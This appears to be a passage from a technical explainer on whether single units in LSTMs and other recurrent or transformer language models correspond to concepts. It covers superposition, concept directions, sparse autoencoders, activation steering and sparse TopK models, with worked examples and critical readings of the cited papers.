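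The proof works because no weighted sum of other tanh units, even with a constant added, can reproduce a given tanh unit. The function as a whole therefore determines which units it contains. Sussmann proved this for networks with a single output in 1992. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) credits Fefferman with the first such result for several layers and extends it. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) proves the same for deep tanh networks that meet a condition on their weights. Other activation functions allow slightly different exchanges. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, also allows a unit to be scaled by a positive factor, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains.

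These theorems are about networks without recurrence, so they don't establish a similar restriction for LSTMs. One seems likely, though, because a recurrent network that runs for ten steps is equivalent to a deep network that reuses the same weights in ten layers.

An LSTM's gates also make it harder to mix units. Suppose units a and b have cell states of 0.8 and 0.5, and the network keeps a with a forget gate of 1 and clears b with a forget gate of 0. In the rotated version, p and q start at 0.21 and 0.92, and both would have to end at 0.57. A forget gate can only shrink a value, so it can't raise p.

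### Distinguished units need not be meaningful

The rotation argument thus fails for ordinary recurrent networks, but we can't infer from this what the units represent. If training produces a tanh network in which every unit responds to both dogs and invoices, the theorem rules out rotating those units just as it would if each unit responded to a single concept.

There may still be a reason for separately trained networks to develop the same units. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) compare two networks that solve the same task. They prove that if weighted sums and constants are enough to convert one network's values into the other's at two adjacent layers, then the units the task uses match one to one in the earlier layer. With ReLU, each of these units bends the network's response at the point where it switches on, and a linear conversion can't remove the bend.

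The share of matched units in a layer is at least m/d, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number that can solve the task. If a task requires 60 units, at least 60% of the units match in a layer of 100, but only 6% are guaranteed to match in a layer of 1,000. The guarantee is therefore stronger for hard tasks and small networks. The proofs cover ReLU and a smooth version of it, but not the tanh units of an LSTM.

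This result fits the finding by Bau and colleagues that separately trained translation models share units. The theorem predicts that networks will have units in common, but those units may not match any concept a person would name. Many of the units Bau and colleagues found, for example, tracked position in the sentence.

### More concepts than units

Superposition is the hypothesis that when a network has more concepts to represent than units, it represents each concept as its own direction, and the directions overlap. Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied this in small artificial networks in 2022.

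Two units can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart, for example (1, 0) for "dog", (−0.5, 0.87) for "car" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "rain". The hidden state is the sum of the directions of the concepts present. To score a concept, the network multiplies each unit's value by the matching entry of the concept's direction and adds the results. Suppose it treats a concept as present when its score is above 0.25.

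| Present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Dog score | Car score | Rain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Car and rain | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network identifies every combination correctly except all three concepts together, which cancel out and look like an empty scene. If the concepts appear independently, this happens in one frame in 8,000 when each is present in 5% of frames, but in one in eight when each is present in half of them. Superposition therefore works best for rare concepts. It also becomes more useful as networks grow, because n units allow only n perpendicular directions, while the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

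Unit 1 helps represent dogs, cars and rain, but someone who looked only at its highest values would label it "dog", since it reaches 1 only when a dog appears alone. Setting it to zero removes the dog score and lowers the score of a lone car from 1 to 0.75.

This kind of code is awkward to update with LSTM gates. With a car in the rain, the two units are at −1 and 0. If the rain stops, they should move to −0.5 and 0.87, but a forget gate only multiplies a unit's value, so it can't move unit 2 away from zero. The network would have to add a correction through the input gate. If rain had its own unit, closing one forget gate would be enough. This is some reason to expect an LSTM to use separate units for facts that it must store and clear at different times, such as whether a subject is singular or plural.

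### Other reasons for mixed responses

A unit can respond to several concepts without superposition. Units p and q in the linear network both respond to dogs and grass, but there are only two concepts, and rotating the units back separates the concepts perfectly. In superposition, no rotation can give each concept its own unit because there are more concepts than units.

A unit can also use different ranges of its value for different concepts, such as around 0.3 for a horse and around 0.9 for a boat. A direction wouldn't separate those concepts either. Or the unit may respond to a single concept that the researcher hasn't thought of. For example, a unit that is active at sunsets, in tunnels and when someone switches off a lamp might respond to falling brightness.

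Each cause needs a different remedy. If the units are merely rotated, a researcher can search for better directions, but superposition requires listing more features than there are units. If a unit represents an unfamiliar concept, only the label needs to change.

### Concept directions in health records

In *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) looked for directions that correspond to concepts in LSTMs trained to predict acute kidney injury, using a method adapted from image networks. For each concept, they selected patients who showed it during a certain period and a matched group who didn't, and recorded the activity of every unit in a layer. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two groups. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, form the concept's direction v.

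The researchers used v to calculate two scores at each time step:

presence = v · (change in activity over a fixed period, scaled to length 1)

influence = v · (gradient of the prediction)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The gradient lists how much the prediction would change for a small increase in each unit. For example, suppose v is (0.6, 0.8). If only the first unit changes, rising by 1, the presence score rises by 0.6. If the first unit changes by −0.8 and the second by 0.6, the score doesn't change, so both units can change considerably while the concept stays the same.

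The method worked well on artificial data with two concepts. Each concept added a wave to its own five measurements and determined its own label. When the LSTM predicted the second label, the second concept's direction clearly influenced the prediction after that concept appeared, while the first concept's direction had almost no influence.

Clinical concepts were harder to capture. The researchers trained a network on intensive care records from a set of 47,296 patients, and it predicted kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead with an AUC of 0.80. They used antibiotics as a stand-in for bacterial infection. The antibiotics classifier was right 61% to 65% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% for guessing. This was too accurate to be due to chance, and the direction influenced the predictions, but even at the best layer the classifier was wrong in more than a third of cases. In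 one patient, the presence score rose shortly before the kidney injury and not when the antibiotics were given.

The direction for a group of painkillers that can damage the kidneys had only a small influence. No classifier for patients' sex did significantly better than guessing. Mincu and colleagues warn that the network may still use this information, since they may have chosen the wrong patients or period.

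They also warn that a user could keep redefining a concept until a direction appears, which is much like picking the best of many units. The influence score predicts only the effect of very small changes. They didn't move the network's activity along a direction to see how far the prediction would shift, so their evidence that the network uses the direction is weaker than the evidence from an ablation that changes the output.

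### Sparse autoencoders for a recurrent state

People must choose a concept before finding its direction, but they name a sparse autoencoder's features only after it has learned them. Young built WriteSAE, a sparse autoencoder for recurrent models whose memory is a matrix.

The main experiments used Gated DeltaNet, a type of recurrent layer in the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B. For each word, the layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q, all lists of numbers, and updates its memory S:

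Sₜ = αₜ (I − βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜvₜᵀ

αₜ is a forget gate for the whole matrix, βₜ scales the update, and multiplying by the identity matrix I leaves the memory unchanged. The product kvᵀ multiplies every entry of k by every entry of v, so k = (1, 2) and v = (3, 5) give a matrix with rows (3, 5) and (6, 10). At a later word, the model reads the memory by multiplying it by that word's query, and q = (1, 0) would retrieve (3, 5) from this matrix.

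The rotation argument partly applies again here. If we replace k, q and S with Rk, Rq and RS for any rotation R, the update keeps its form and the values read at each word stay the same. This works because the memory has a single gate αₜ, whereas an LSTM has a separate forget gate for each unit. Unless the steps that compute k and q single out particular entries, we have no reason to expect one entry of this memory to match a concept.

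WriteSAE therefore uses features, called atoms, that have the same form as kvᵀ. To test them, Young replaced what the model had written to memory for a word with the most active atom, then measured how far the model's output probabilities moved from the original ones. In 92.4% of 4,851 cases, inserting the atom changed the probabilities less than deleting the write without replacing it. The table shows the median change, where 0 means no change.

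| Layer | Learned atom inserted | Write deleted | Random atom inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 |

The atoms capture something the model uses, but they replace the writes imperfectly. In layers 1 and 17, replacing a write with its atom still changes the probabilities about 70% as much as deleting the write.

Young also derived a formula for how an atom changes the score of a possible next word:

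change in score ≈ (share that survives the forget gates) × (match with the later query) × (match with the word)

If half the atom survives and the two matches are 0.8 and 2, the score rises by 0.8. For eight atoms, the formula explained a median of 98% of the variance in the measured changes. It was much less accurate when Young used it to design new writes to promote a chosen word. The score moved in the right direction in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between predicted and actual changes was only 0.16.

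Stronger edits could control the text in some cases. Young wrote a chosen direction into memory at three consecutive positions, at three times the usual strength. Words that the model had originally ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in all 300 continuations, up from a third. The other three groups of target words had no successes, so the success rate across all 1,200 trials was 25%.

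These edits promote particular words, which is easier than controlling a concept. In a larger Qwen model, Young amplified features that were more active on proper nouns, but the share of capitalized words stayed at about 8.6%. Amplifying features associated with the ends of sentences reduced line breaks by a third, which few people would have predicted from the features' description.

The method's results also depend heavily on the model and the training run. The replacement test succeeded in 88.1% of cases on Mamba-2, but only 48% on the larger Qwen model, no better than chance. When Young retrained the autoencoder from different random weights, fewer than 1% of atoms had a close match. A researcher who names an atom "proper noun" may therefore be unable to find it again in a second autoencoder, even though the language model hasn't changed.

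### Steering a state-space model

Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, changed a recurrent model's activity without naming any concepts. They chose layer 20 of Mamba-130M, where information seemed most congested. From its 768 components, which they call subspaces, they selected 668 whose activity varied strongly between texts. They set each of these to zero in turn and measured how much less accurately the model predicted the next word.

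Removing any one of 435 components lowered accuracy by at least 2%, and the researchers multiplied these components by 5 whenever the model ran. Removing another 155 made little difference, and they multiplied those by 2. The intervention therefore changes 77% of the components in the layer, although the researchers describe the bottleneck as a small set of subspaces.

Steering raised performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. In Mamba-130M, accuracy at finding a fact hidden in a long text rose from 84% to 92%, and accuracy on questions about long texts rose from 66.7% to 76.0%. The results for IFEval, a test of following instructions, are inconsistent. Sunku Mohan and colleagues report that this model gained most on IFEval, but a table in the same paper gives an accuracy of 72.5% both with and without steering.

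The experiment suggests that scaling parts of a recurrent state can improve a model. The choice of parts seems to matter, since scaling random components in layer 20 lowered accuracy on IFEval to 67.0%. But the researchers chose the helpful components for their effect on accuracy, so the improvement is not evidence that any of them matches a concept.

### Directions that change with context

A fixed direction may not control a concept reliably even if it identifies the concept well. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested this with 50 concepts in four transformer language models. They measured a concept's strength by the total probability P of words that express it. For a small movement along a direction, the change in P is approximately

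capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how strongly the movement affects the scores of possible next words in general. Responsiveness equals √(P(1 − P)), so it is small when the concept's words are very unlikely or almost certain. Alignment, from −1 to 1, is the correlation between the changes in the scores and the words that express the concept. With a capacity of 2, a P of 0.01 and an alignment of 0.3, P changes by about 0.06 per unit of movement. If P were 0.0001, the change would be about 0.006.

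Shafran and Geva then calculated the direction that would best promote each concept in different contexts. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept were almost perpendicular. In later layers they were more similar, but in most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2, where 1 means the same direction. When they applied the best direction from one context to another, it achieved less than 10% of the alignment of the new context's own best direction in early layers and at most 40% in later ones.

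The effect of a direction also depends on where in the text it is added. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", adding a direction for "green" at the word "green" had 3.2 times as much effect on the answer as adding it at the last word. The last word had a higher capacity, but its alignment was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at "green".

These results count against single units as well as fixed combinations, because a unit is also a fixed direction. A fixed direction can still be somewhat useful. If the best directions in many contexts all have a cosine similarity of 0.2 with one another, their average has a similarity of about 0.45 with each of them. Using the average would give mediocre control in all of those contexts, rather than excellent control in one. The experiments used transformers, and nobody seems to have repeated them with an LSTM.

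Shafran and Geva also found that the best direction for detecting a concept differs from the best one for promoting it. They trained classifiers that could use only directions with a high capacity. These classifiers detected concepts with a median accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary classifiers, but steering with them worked better, with median gains of 17% to 118% depending on the model. A unit that detects a concept very well may likewise be a poor choice for editing it.

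### The case for single units

Units are much easier to work with than the alternatives. Reading one requires no labelled examples or second network, and changing one means replacing a single number. Everyone who studies a particular network also works with the same units, whereas retraining an autoencoder changes its atoms. Networks with named concept states depend on this simplicity because their users edit one value at a time.

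Some recurrent networks also develop small groups of units with a clear role. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate a process that switches randomly between hidden states, each with its own typical outputs. The networks received only random noise as input. In a 150-unit network trained to imitate a two-state process, they found two groups of three "kick neurons". One group started the switch from the first state to the second, and the other started the switch back.

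When Torre and colleagues silenced the six units, the network stayed trapped in its current state. When they doubled the units' activity, the network overshot the other state. But two larger populations, with about 70 units, accumulate the noise that activates these six, and cutting off this input also trapped the network. Someone who examined only the six units would know what triggers a switch but not what determines its timing.

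Training can also make units easier to read. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which each layer except the last two keeps only its 64 largest activations and sets the rest to zero. They reduced the smaller activations gradually over the first fifth of training because this helped the model learn.

Entropy measures how widely a unit's activity is spread over the vocabulary, and is lower when the unit responds to fewer words. It was about 8 to 9.5 in much of the ordinary model and 6 to 7 in the sparse layers. If these figures use natural logarithms, an entropy of 9 is equivalent to responding equally to about 8,100 words, and 6.5 to about 665. Units in the sparse layers were much more selective, but most still responded to far more than one word or concept.

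Takahashi and colleagues also increased the activation of one unit at a time while the model continued the phrase "Once upon a time". Increasing a unit labelled "work" produced a story about a power plant and engines, and increasing one labelled "number" produced a meaningless string of number words. They chose these units for their selectivity and published only a few examples, so it's unclear how many other units would work as well.

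The sparse models were less capable, as the table shows for models with 24 layers. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, so lower is better. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, mostly with four possible answers, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Model | Units per layer | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
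| Ordinary | 1,024 | 11.76 | 56.3% | 31.6% |
| TopK | 1,024 | 14.96 | 30.5% | 33.3% |
| Ordinary | 2,048 | 9.33 | 64.1% | 38.8% |
| TopK | 2,048 | 11.63 | 32.6% | 35.1% |

Takahashi and colleagues describe the losses on ARC as small, but on ARC-Easy the sparse models scored only 5 to 8 points above guessing. Doubling the number of units brought perplexity back to the level of the smaller ordinary model but did not recover the lost accuracy on these questions.

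The same rule would be riskier in an LSTM, which can't look back at earlier words as a transformer can and so loses whatever it deletes from its cell state. A unit that stores whether a subject is singular or plural may have to hold that value for many words while other units are more active, and the rule could delete it. It would probably be safer to limit how many units produce an output at each step and leave the cell states alone.
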